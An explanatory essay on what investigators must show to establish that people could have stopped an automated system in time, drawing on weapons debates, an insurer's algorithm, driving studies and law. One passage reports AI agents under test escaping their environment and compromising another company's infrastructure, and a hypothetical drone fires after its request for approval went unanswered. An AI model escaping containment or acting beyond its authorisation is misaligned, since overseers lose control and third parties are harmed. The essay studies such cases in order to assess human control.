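# How to verify that people could still stop an automated system before its effects became irreversible

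## What must be shown after the event

Many automated systems that can do lasting harm have a person assigned to approve, watch or halt what they do. Examples include weapons, aircraft, trading software, self-driving cars and programs that decide insurance claims. When harm occurs, the organisation that ran the system often answers that a human was "in the loop", meaning that a person had some part in what led to the harm. An investigator, such as an accident board, court, regulator or military inquiry, then has to decide whether that person could have prevented it.

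Suppose an operator, the person who can stop or refuse while the system runs, sits at a console with one button. Software searches an area for the heat of an engine. When it finds a match, a light comes on, the operator presses the button, and a missile launches. The engine turns out to belong to a school bus. This case combines two examples from *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by Article 36, a British organisation that works against needless harm from weapons. The memo describes a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information, and a heat sensor that could mistake a tractor, a lorry or a school bus for an armoured vehicle. The console's log will show when the button was pressed and perhaps by whom, which proves that a human acted. It won't show whether the operator had any reason to hold back, whether her orders allowed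 her to, or whether the missile would have stayed where it was if she had done nothing.

### The four parts of the claim

The claim that a human could have prevented the harm holds, and an outsider has reason to believe it, only if four things are true of the same event:

1. An identifiable person or body had stop authority, the recognised right to halt, refuse, delay or override the action.
2. That person had a usable warning, and could still act on it, before the last reversible point: the latest moment at which some available action would still have prevented the irreversible effect.
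3. The stop would have worked. The system would have obeyed it, and there was no bypass, no route by which the action could take effect without passing the point where a human could refuse it.
4. Evidence supports each of these for the event in question, and not merely for systems of that kind.

Authority, time and a working stop are facts about the event, and an investigator may lack the evidence to prove them even if all three were present. To be able to stop the system, one person must have had all three at the same moment. For example, a night-shift supervisor may have the authority to halt the system but hear of a fault too late, while a technician sees the fault in time but is not allowed to use the switch without the supervisor's permission. Neither could have stopped the system, even though the switch worked. A refusal that would have prevented the effect is called an *effective refusal*.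 The term *nominal control* describes a role that exists on paper but could not have changed the outcome.

Showing that an operator could have stopped the system does not require showing that the operator would have. An operator who had the authority, the warning and a working switch but chose to let the action continue was in control and may have to answer for it. In the school bus case, the light looks the same for a tank and for a bus, so it gives no usable warning, and the second condition fails whether or not the switch worked.

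LUMINA-30, a set of criteria self-published in 2026, contains nearly the same retrospective test: whether human refusal was "available, executable, and verifiable before irreversible impact became unavoidable". Its publisher describes the criteria as non-binding and claims no affiliation with public institutions or standards organisations. No official body is known to have adopted them.

### Forms of intervention

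The phrase "in the loop" covers several powers, and they differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Form | What the person does | If the person does nothing | What an investigator has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Permits an action that waits for permission | The action does not happen | The system would really have waited |
| Veto within a time limit | Cancels an action that is about to go ahead | The action goes ahead when the limit expires | The limit left time to read, judge and respond |
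| Interruption | Halts an action already under way | The action runs to its end | The irreversible part still lay ahead, and the system could remain halted without causing further harm |
| Takeover | Takes the task from the system and performs it | The system carries on | The person could grasp the situation and had working controls |
| Rollback | Reverses a completed action | The effect stays | The effect was still reversible in fact |

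An organisation can describe both a person who must approve an action and a person who can only veto it as humans in the loop, but if that person is inattentive, a harmful action is blocked in the first case and goes ahead in the second. Some designs change the form of human control during a single event. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would allow certain systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells to fire automatically, provided they wait for a human decision until safety compels them to respond. Until then, the system needs the operator's approval to fire. Afterwards it acts alone, so an investigator has to know whether it fired before or after that point.

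Limits that people set beforehand also influence what a system does, but they do not let anyone stop it once it is running. A sensor-fused munition, for example, searches a chosen area and strikes the first object that matches its target profile. The commander picks the area shortly before launch but, as Article 36 pointed out, has no say after that in what the weapon hits within it. A small area and a short search make it more likely that the commander knows what is there, but the last chance to prevent the strike is still at launch.

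*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements more formally. It models them using the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that pauses at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and continues computing with the answer. Here the source is the human. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program's path forks there and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Trivial monitoring involves no real queries, and the person can only let the program run or halt it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. An endpoint action involves one real query, whose answer becomes the output, as when the planner offers several routes. An involved interaction has more than one real query, as when the planner consults the driver throughout on departure time, stops and type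 of route.

Chiodo and colleagues see the most potential for safety in involved interaction, but their ranking does not carry over to prevention. They do not count halting as an output, so they class a person with only a stop button as a trivial monitor. Yet a halt may be all that prevention requires, and they themselves call it a crucial safety role. A real choice also guarantees little if every option does the same damage. Their model also assumes that the machine halts as soon as it reads the stop symbol, whereas an investigator must find out whether the actual system would have stopped.

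The test does carry over. It is whether the outcome could have differed if the human had answered differently and everything else had stayed the same. If a benefits officer's "no" returns a file to a queue from which the software approves it the next morning, the officer was not asked a real question. The same researchers concede that the test is hard to apply in practice, because a machine may ignore or even invert the answers it receives while its interface appears to consult the person.

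### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures before or while the system runs. Oversight either happens afterwards or works through policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or changes the incentives for next time. On this account, an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly is oversight, and it can help prevent a failure only if the person then has a control to use.

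Audits, board reviews, liability and rights of appeal may all be worth having, but their existence does not show an investigator that anyone could have stopped a particular event. Whether a safeguard could have prevented an effect depends on which effect is at issue. A patient's appeal against an insurer's refusal cannot have prevented the refusal, but it can still prevent the medical harm if the appeal body can rule before treatment would come too late. Similarly, rollback cannot prevent the change it reverses, but it can prevent later effects if it happens in time.

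Manheim and Homewood admit that a system's border depends partly on how the system is described. In their example, a human quality inspector works at the end of an automated production line. A manager can describe the inspector as oversight from outside the system or as a human in the loop inside it, without changing anything on the factory floor. The last reversible point depends less on description. If the harm comes from defective goods reaching customers, the test is whether the inspector could reject an item before it left the building, whatever the job is called.

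They are more critical of having a worker approve a decision that a computer has already made, which they write provides "a veneer of human oversight" over an automated process. They do not conclude that every human in the loop is a sham, but they ask for deliberate design and a substantive argument that the arrangement, as built, gives the person control. Whoever claims that it does has the burden of proving it.

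### Certifying a design and verifying an event

A regulator who certifies a design in advance asks whether systems of that type respond to a stop under test conditions. An investigator asks whether people could still have stopped a particular unit on the day of the event, given its software version, the staff on shift and anything that had already broken. A sound certificate does not answer the investigator's question, and the design may still be unsafe even if one event was well controlled.

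Arms control researchers met this difficulty early, because the same armed drone can fire on a person's command or on its own. Gubrud and Altmann, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, observed that switching between the two could be as simple as changing a software setting. They thought it would be virtually impossible to verify that the code contained no such option, and that the inspection would be far too intrusive for states to accept. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that inspectors who read the code and found no such option would have learned little, since the owner could upload another version soon afterwards.

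The two therefore proposed checking after the fact. The armed force would record each attack, including what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. It would keep the record and give an international body only a short code computed from it, so that any later change to the record could be detected. Months later, the body could ask for the record itself.

Such a scheme, if it works, shows that a command from a known console preceded the shot. It is harder to verify that a person could have stopped the system. If someone had stopped it in time, there would be no harm to investigate, so investigators see only cases in which a stop failed, came too late or was never tried. A failed attempt at least leaves a trace, although it does not show whether an earlier one would have worked. If nobody tried, the record contains no attempt to examine, and the investigator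 has to work out what would have happened, for example whether the operator's refusal at two minutes past the hour would have prevented the effect.

The claim that people could have stopped the system is what philosophers call a counterfactual. Engineers routinely make such claims and defend them well, although no record can strictly prove what never took place. For example, they can use measured speed, gradient and braking force to calculate that a train would have stopped short of a junction if the driver had braked at the signal. Evidence that people could have stopped an automated system is similar. It includes tests on the same software version, earlier stops in similar conditions, the state of the communication link at that minute, and the seconds between the warning and the effect. Certification is also evidence, and its weight depends on how closely the event resembled the test.

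Disproving the claim is often easier than proving it, because it fails if any one condition is not met. Altmann lists signs that would cast doubt on human control of an attack, such as reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any realistic number of operators could direct. An investigator who established either sign would not need to work out what the operator might have done.

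### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The investigator is looking for what is usually called *meaningful human control*, which is human influence over an automated system sufficient for its effects to depend on human judgement. The phrase became widely used in the weapons debate of 2013. In March of that year, a British minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and said this would be entirely legal if the controlling system weighed the legal principles properly.

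Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) argued that "human control" excludes nothing unless it is defined further, because a human always sets some parameters of a mission. It called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with at least three requirements: adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

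The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" was soon shortened to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the shorter phrase was coming into use and that readers could take it to mean control over weapon systems in general, or over their critical functions. This matters for verification because an investigator can check control over one attack against the record of that attack, but has no single event against which to check control over "the system".

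Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, based the concept on two premises: a machine that applies force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, without awareness of what is going on, does not supply the missing control. They used "meaningful" mainly to signal that the concept still needs an agreed definition. Their elements were predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a capacity for timely intervention; and accountability, spread over the periods before, during and after use. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention could come from a human or from another system or process. An automatic cut-out might therefore satisfy that element even if no person could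 have stopped the system.

Philosophers later applied the phrase beyond warfare, to self-driving cars, with two conditions called tracking and tracing. Chiodo and colleagues ask when a human's place in an automated decision amounts to meaningful control, and they think Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, treats this question too simply.

States still dispute the threshold. In September 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, agreed by consensus on a non-binding text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but that late changes removed its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those are largely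 the properties that would let an outsider check whether the control was real. Days later Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the review conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

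## What makes authority to stop a system real

States have not agreed on how much human control is enough, but an investigator can still distinguish an operator who could have refused from one who only held the post. To have a real power to refuse, an operator needs a recognised right to stop the system, enough knowledge to see that something needs stopping, time to decide, and freedom to refuse without punishment. A job description may establish the right without showing whether the other three conditions were met.

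### Recognised authority

An operator lacks authority if she needs a permission that may not come, or if the people who would carry out her order feel free to ignore it. The red button beside an escalator avoids both problems, because anyone present may press it. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has dealt with stopping machines from railways to AI, Perez (2026) shows that even this arrangement can fail. On 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later.

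People could have stopped that escalator much sooner. The danger was in plain view and the riders had the right to stop it, but they may not have known they had that right. Staff in a workplace may also be unsure what they are allowed to do, so an investigator should find out both what the rules were and what staff believed the rules let them do.

Authority can also work in practice when its legal basis is doubtful. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, an AI developer, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, and that a presidential order signed a week earlier did not say who may order a halt. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied, and its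 compliance matters more than the legal argument when judging only whether someone could have stopped the system. Conversely, a safety officer may have a statutory right to halt production but little practical authority if shift managers routinely restart the line. An investigator therefore needs to know both the written rule and what happened when people used it.

Authority to stop a system always has a scope, and a stop within that scope may leave the activity running elsewhere. In July 2026, some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing, programs that carry out tasks on their own, found a way out of their test environment. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but it had authority only over its own network, not over the agents. OpenAI had that authority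 but did not know what the agents had done until it traced the intrusion to them four days later. An investigator who asks whether someone could have stopped the agents therefore has to specify which effect they mean and whose machines it occurred on.

### Knowledge

An operator has relevant knowledge if the information in front of her would look different in a case that called for a refusal. The light in the school bus case did not meet this condition, because it looked the same either way. The condition is harder to judge when the information looks complete but is false.

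In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source material, including details of the ship's manifest, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which relays CNN's account. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable (Ynetnews, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*).

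Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. They halted the operation before anyone boarded the ship. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command that supplied the underlying intelligence responded to CNN's questions. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN's unnamed sources, so their reports don't confirm it.

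No automated system took any action here. People gave the orders and could recall the aircraft, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they lacked authority. But until someone checked, they did not know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. If the boarding had gone ahead, the record would probably have shown a human decision at every step, each reasonable given the report.

It seems fair to judge control by what a person could have found out in the time available, with the means at hand. The officials did find out, so by that test people had control of this operation, if narrowly. How reassuring that is depends on why they looked, which nobody has said. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which verification procedures came before the report reached the boarding force. A rule requiring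 someone to check the source before a boarding would apply again next time, whereas one officer happening to be suspicious would have been luck. Officials told CNN that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output. A source quoted in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* also said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

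Sometimes people with the authority to overrule a system can't identify its mistakes, however much they check. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe an employer whose software scores video interviews on facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice, then lists the candidates who go through. The employer gets no explanation of the scores. A recruiter there might be allowed to add a rejected candidate back to the list, but she can't tell from her screen which one the software rejected wrongly.

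### Time to decide

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, opens an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute with a hypothetical drone strike. An armed drone detects what it classes as enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It alerts its operators and requests authority to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. Two seconds later the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

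The operator had at most fourteen seconds to notice the alert, study the picture, judge who was in or near the vehicle, and answer. Few people would call that a considered decision, though researchers measure how quickly and reliably people can make such judgements, and those measurements matter more than intuition. The short window was only part of the problem. The drone requested authority to fire, which suggests that it needed approval first, and then fired without it. The operator had only a veto with a time limit, and the form of the request concealed this.

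If the system had treated silence as refusal, the same fifteen seconds would have been ample. The request would have lapsed while the operator was still thinking, and the six people would have lived. An investigator therefore cannot say whether an operator had enough time without knowing what the system does when the time runs out, and this default is more likely to determine the outcome when the window is short.

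Defaulting to not firing could cause deaths if the target is an incoming missile. In Trabucco's scenario, though, the deadline marked the end of what the drone had identified as optimal conditions for a strike, and nothing in the story suggests that the vehicle was about to attack anyone. The armed force stood to lose an opportunity, and the drone's designers had built it to strike without approval rather than miss that opportunity.

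### Freedom to refuse

An organisation can give its staff the right, the facts and the time to overrule a machine, and then punish them for doing it. The best-documented dispute over this concerns naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group that managed nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient should stay by comparing them with a database of six million others.

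According to documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT and summarised by Ars Technica, naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 per cent. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. A lawsuit filed that November, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al Complaint* (2023), alleges that the company set the 1 per cent target to limit employees' discretion to depart from the prediction.

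In one case that Ross and Herman reported for STAT, the predicted stay was 16.6 days. The 1 per cent target would allow about four extra hours, so a single extra day would be about six times the allowance. The target may not have applied to each patient separately, since STAT's summary of its series, *Denied by AI*, describes it as "overall". If a case manager had a hundred patients with that same prediction, the target would allow 16.6 extra days across their combined 1,660. She could give two of them an extra week each. After that, almost every day she added to one patient's stay would have to come off another's.

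The company repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. A spokesperson told KFF Health News, in *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that naviHealth did not use it to make coverage decisions, that it was meant to help plan a patient's discharge, and that its predictions "are estimates only". The company responded similarly to the lawsuit and, as The Hospitalist reported, said it had no merit.

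Some of this is compatible with the target. A prediction can be an estimate, and a person can make the final decision, even when that person's job depends on agreeing with the estimate. The claim that the prediction played no part in coverage is harder to reconcile with the 16.6-day case. Two days before the patient was denied payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The plaintiffs' account of the company's motive, however, is an allegation. The case manager who told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing the target said that it had also faulted her for late paperwork, so her dismissal does not show what would have happened if she had only missed the target.

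Freedom from punishment is a condition of stop authority because stop authority is a *recognised* right, and an employer who dismisses people for using a right does not recognise it. This applies even when the employee could have prevented the harm, as when a case manager's decision to extend a stay would have stood and kept the patient covered even if she was fired for it. Punishment is therefore evidence that the authority was not real, and it counts most heavily against an organisation that points to those same employees as its safeguard.

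Sanctions for carelessness need not have this effect. A hospital may discipline a nurse for switching off a ventilator alarm without looking at the patient and still sincerely support her right to use her judgement. The naviHealth target, by contrast, measured distance from the algorithm's prediction, regardless of whether the case manager or the algorithm was right about the patient. To find out which kind of sanction an organisation applies, an investigator can compare what happened to employees whose refusals proved correct with what happened to those who never refused.

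### Tracking, tracing and the power to do otherwise

The four conditions start from the operator, whereas the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control starts from the system, meaning the machines together with the people who work with them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate for engineers. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects can be traced to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

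Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does, so it tracks temperature. Someone who changes jobs only when the new one pays more tracks money, whatever they say about the work. By the same reasoning, the drone in Trabucco's scenario tracked the closing of its strike window. The operator's hesitation was a reason to hold back, but it did not change what the drone did. As an example of a failure of tracing, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a supervisor of an automated car who does not understand traffic rules.

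Both conditions can hold, however, when nobody can stop the system. Suppose a commander launches a guided munition at a tank, understanding exactly how the munition works. It reliably turns away from civilian vehicles, so it responds to the right reasons, and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands it. A minute after launch, the commander learns that the tank's crew has surrendered, but he cannot recall the munition. A defender of the account could fairly reply that surrender is a relevant reason, so a munition that ignores it fails the tracking condition. But a sensor that could recognise a white flag would fix that failure and still leave the commander unable to stop the strike.

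The gap comes from the theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) uses a driving-school car to distinguish two kinds of control. A learner decides to turn right and steers right. The instructor, who has a second set of controls, also wants to go right and does nothing. If the learner had tried to go left, the instructor would have forced the car to the right.

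The learner has *guidance control* over the turn because the car goes right through her own steering, and her steering responds to reasons. If she had seen good reason to go another way, her steering would have taken the car there without the instructor's intervention. This test considers only the process that actually produced the turn, so it leaves the instructor out. *Regulative control* is the power both to do the thing and to do otherwise, which the learner lacks because the car was going right whatever she did. Fischer and Ravizza argued that moral responsibility requires only guidance control, so the learner can be responsible for a turn she could not have avoided.

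An operator at a weapons console studies the images, concludes for good reasons that the target is lawful, and presses "approve". She does not know that the software would have launched at the deadline whichever button she pressed. Her judgement was informed and her own, and it led to the launch, so on Fischer and Ravizza's view she may well be responsible for it. She still could not have prevented the launch, however sound her judgement was.

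A power to stop a system requires regulative control, and evidence of guidance control cannot substitute for it. A thousand careful approvals may show that operators thought hard before each launch, but one refusal that the system obeyed, in service or in a realistic test, is better evidence of whether they could have prevented the next launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing to make sure that some person would be properly answerable for what an autonomous system does. Leaving out the power to stop is not a defect in a theory of responsibility, but it means a system can pass their test and still fail an investigator's test of whether people could have stopped it.

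Regulative control is not sufficient either, since an operator with a working button and a blank screen has nothing to base the choice on. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come close to joining the two when they propose that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. They apply their proposals to a car that drives whole trips by itself. The driver may take her hands off the wheel but must take over whenever the car asks. She has full authority to take control, but the manufacturer has done little to keep her able to use it. The car does not monitor whether she is alert, and the manufacturer advertises how little she has to do.

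### What the law requires of the person

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these conditions into duties. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use such systems. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 14 can therefore serve as a standard for assessing an event in 2026, but nobody can have breached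 it by then. The Act excludes military systems.

Data-protection law has applied for longer but is narrower. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This gives organisations an incentive to add a human as a formality. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, however, Article 22 still covers a decision if that person routinely adopts the machine's result without any actual influence over it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. A European insurer with a 1 per cent target would probably struggle to argue that its case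 managers decided independently of the algorithm.

British law now uses a similar test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, has published guidance on what reviewers need. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose recommendations do not bind the government, addressed the question in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the mere presence of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

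| Test | Authority | Knowledge | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The user organisation must assign people with the necessary authority | The person can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and guard against over-reliance | The person must have the necessary support; no express protection from penalty |
| EU data-protection guidelines | The reviewer can change the decision | The reviewer is competent and considers all the relevant data | No express protection from penalty |
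| UK Information Commissioner's guidance | The reviewer can go against the recommendation | The reviewer weighs the recommendation against the input data and other factors | Staff have incentives and support to override |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Crick adds permission and practical power to act | The reviewer is sufficiently informed | The reviewer is independent, with a view that the system's output has not simply shaped |

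The tests agree most on knowledge and least on freedom. Only the British regulator mentions incentives, the subject of the naviHealth dispute. None of the tests sets a minimum time. Crick, a computer scientist who advises a British government department but wrote in a personal capacity, adds his own requirement that the reviewer be able to act on an independent judgement within the time available. He also mentions the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), which tells departments to keep human control at the stages where it matters and to have people validate high-risk decisions, but leaves each department to work out which stages those are.

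Perez finds the same vagueness across the field. Of the forty AI governance instruments he examined from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven had binding requirements about stopping. He argues that a stop is an institutional practice that includes a device, and that any rule about it has to settle what can be interrupted, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts.

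Authority to stop a system also depends on how much proof an organisation demands before a halt. An operator may know enough to be worried but not enough to meet that standard. If a plant manager will accept only a confirmed fault, a technician with a strong suspicion has no usable authority until the fault is confirmed, perhaps by the damage it causes. The US government, by contrast, obtained the withdrawal of Anthropic's models without disclosing any specific finding. Anthropic wanted the power to block a release to be governed by a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". A lower standard of proof makes a stop more likely to come in time but also more likely to be wrong. Wrong stops can themselves do harm, as when someone needlessly presses an escalator's stop button and injures riders.

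People who know about a problem may have no authority to act on it. KFF Health News quotes an advocate for patients who said that, whenever insurers cut short a nursing-home stay in the cases she saw, the medical staff treating the patient disagreed. Those clinicians had examined the patient, but their knowledge did not stop the denial, because the people entitled to decide worked elsewhere. An investigator who finds that "nobody knew" has reason to ask whether somebody did know but had no standing to be heard.

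Perez also tried to measure which element is usually missing. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm under a protocol he had fixed in advance. There was no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where one had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional in informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical in physical harms and incidents involving AI agents. The 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often stops work in general, since a system that is stopped early seldom causes an incident. The difference between kinds of harm is more useful. It suggests checking authority first when the system decides about money or benefits, and the mechanism first when it moves or acts by itself.

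### The last operator, or the people who set the limits

Trabucco uses the story of the expired request to argue that "did the operator have control?" is the wrong question. Long before the alert appeared, developers had set limits on the software's behaviour, and a campaign planner had chosen to use the weapon there. She would look for human control in those choices as well. She concedes that requiring a person to authorise each attack secures control, but it gives up the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. Supervision alone is weak because one person cannot keep up with a fast system or a swarm, and attention drifts when a slow system waits for hours. Designers also affect the operator's judgement, since an operator who sees a 95 per cent probability that the target is hostile may decide differently from one who sees a 5 per cent probability that it is not.

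She also argues that the law of armed conflict already requires adequate information about the target, which Article 36 made part of meaningful human control. The law does not expressly require human control, but it does require weapons, and the ways forces use them, to comply with existing duties such as telling civilians from combatants.

The case for the last operator rests on what people involved earlier could not have known. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that even the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. A designer working years earlier knows even less. A limit set in advance protects only against the situations its author foresaw. In Trabucco's own scenario, the planner had authorised strikes in remote areas, and the drone fired one second before it predicted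 the vehicle would reach the houses. By that prediction the drone kept to the limit, but a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would have been only about 14 metres from the houses.

People design and deploy every automated system, and they could have declined to. If that choice counts as the power to stop a system, then people could have stopped every harm a machine has ever done, and saying that they could have stopped a particular system no longer distinguishes it from any other.

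For an investigator who wants to know whether people could still have prevented a particular effect, only a power that someone held while the system was running seems to count. When the operator had no real power, the explanation usually lies with people who made decisions earlier. In Trabucco's scenario, someone designed the drone to fire without an answer, and someone else accepted it into service in that condition. The operator has the power to stop a system only if others build it in. American legislators understood this in 1893 when, as Perez recounts, they required interstate railway companies to fit continuous brakes so that the engine driver could control the train's speed.

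The last operator may be someone other than the person at the console. A commander who can recall a drone in flight, or suspend all strikes after the first mistake, also has authority to stop the system, and the same conditions apply to her. She may be freer to refuse than the person at the console but know much less about what is on the screen.

International law will not settle the dispute soon. Before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, and because the convention works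 by consensus, a single state can block an agreement. The resulting two-year mandate reflects the need for consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president's explanation that the parties settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". He expects the talks to clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate.

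## Whether the person in charge would have noticed and refused

Suppose an operator had the right to refuse and a working control, but still let a harmful action through. An investigator can learn more from how she handled other cases than from her employer, who may say that she would have stopped the action if she had seen anything wrong. No record can confirm that claim, because she never refused, and her own assurance is weak evidence. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would not. For the other cases, the investigator can check how long the operator spent on each, how often she refused, and how many known mistakes she caught.

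Two well-studied human weaknesses are also reasons to doubt employers' assurances. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *Vigilance loss* is the decline in attention that occurs when someone watches a system that seldom needs help. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people supervising automation struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods, and their minds wander when the task is monotonous.

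### Watching without acting

An experiment at Volvo Cars suggests that a camera pointed at the operator can't settle whether she would have noticed a problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, follow another car on a test track in a car that steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds before the driver's car would have hit it.

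The car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. It did not brake for the other 76, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had told all 76 to supervise the car and intervene when necessary. Sixty had also had half an hour of training, which covered the car's inability to detect objects in the road. Half of those sixty got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of these thirty still crashed. Most of the drivers who crashed explained that they had trusted the car. Those who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object.

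The 28 per cent is not an estimate for public roads, because the drivers knew they were in a study, researchers sat in the car with them, and hitting a balloon or a bag is not very frightening. But the experiment does distinguish seeing a hazard from understanding that one has to act on it. Footage of an operator facing the screen with her hand near the switch therefore leaves open whether she would have used it. Footage of an operator who isn't paying attention is more informative. For example, *Preface to the Special Issue* reports that the backup driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 was watching television on her phone.

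Supervising also slows people who do act. In a driving simulator, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when they supervised a car that controlled its own steering and speed than when they drove it themselves. An investigator who assumes the reaction times of ordinary driving will therefore overestimate how quickly a supervising driver could have responded.

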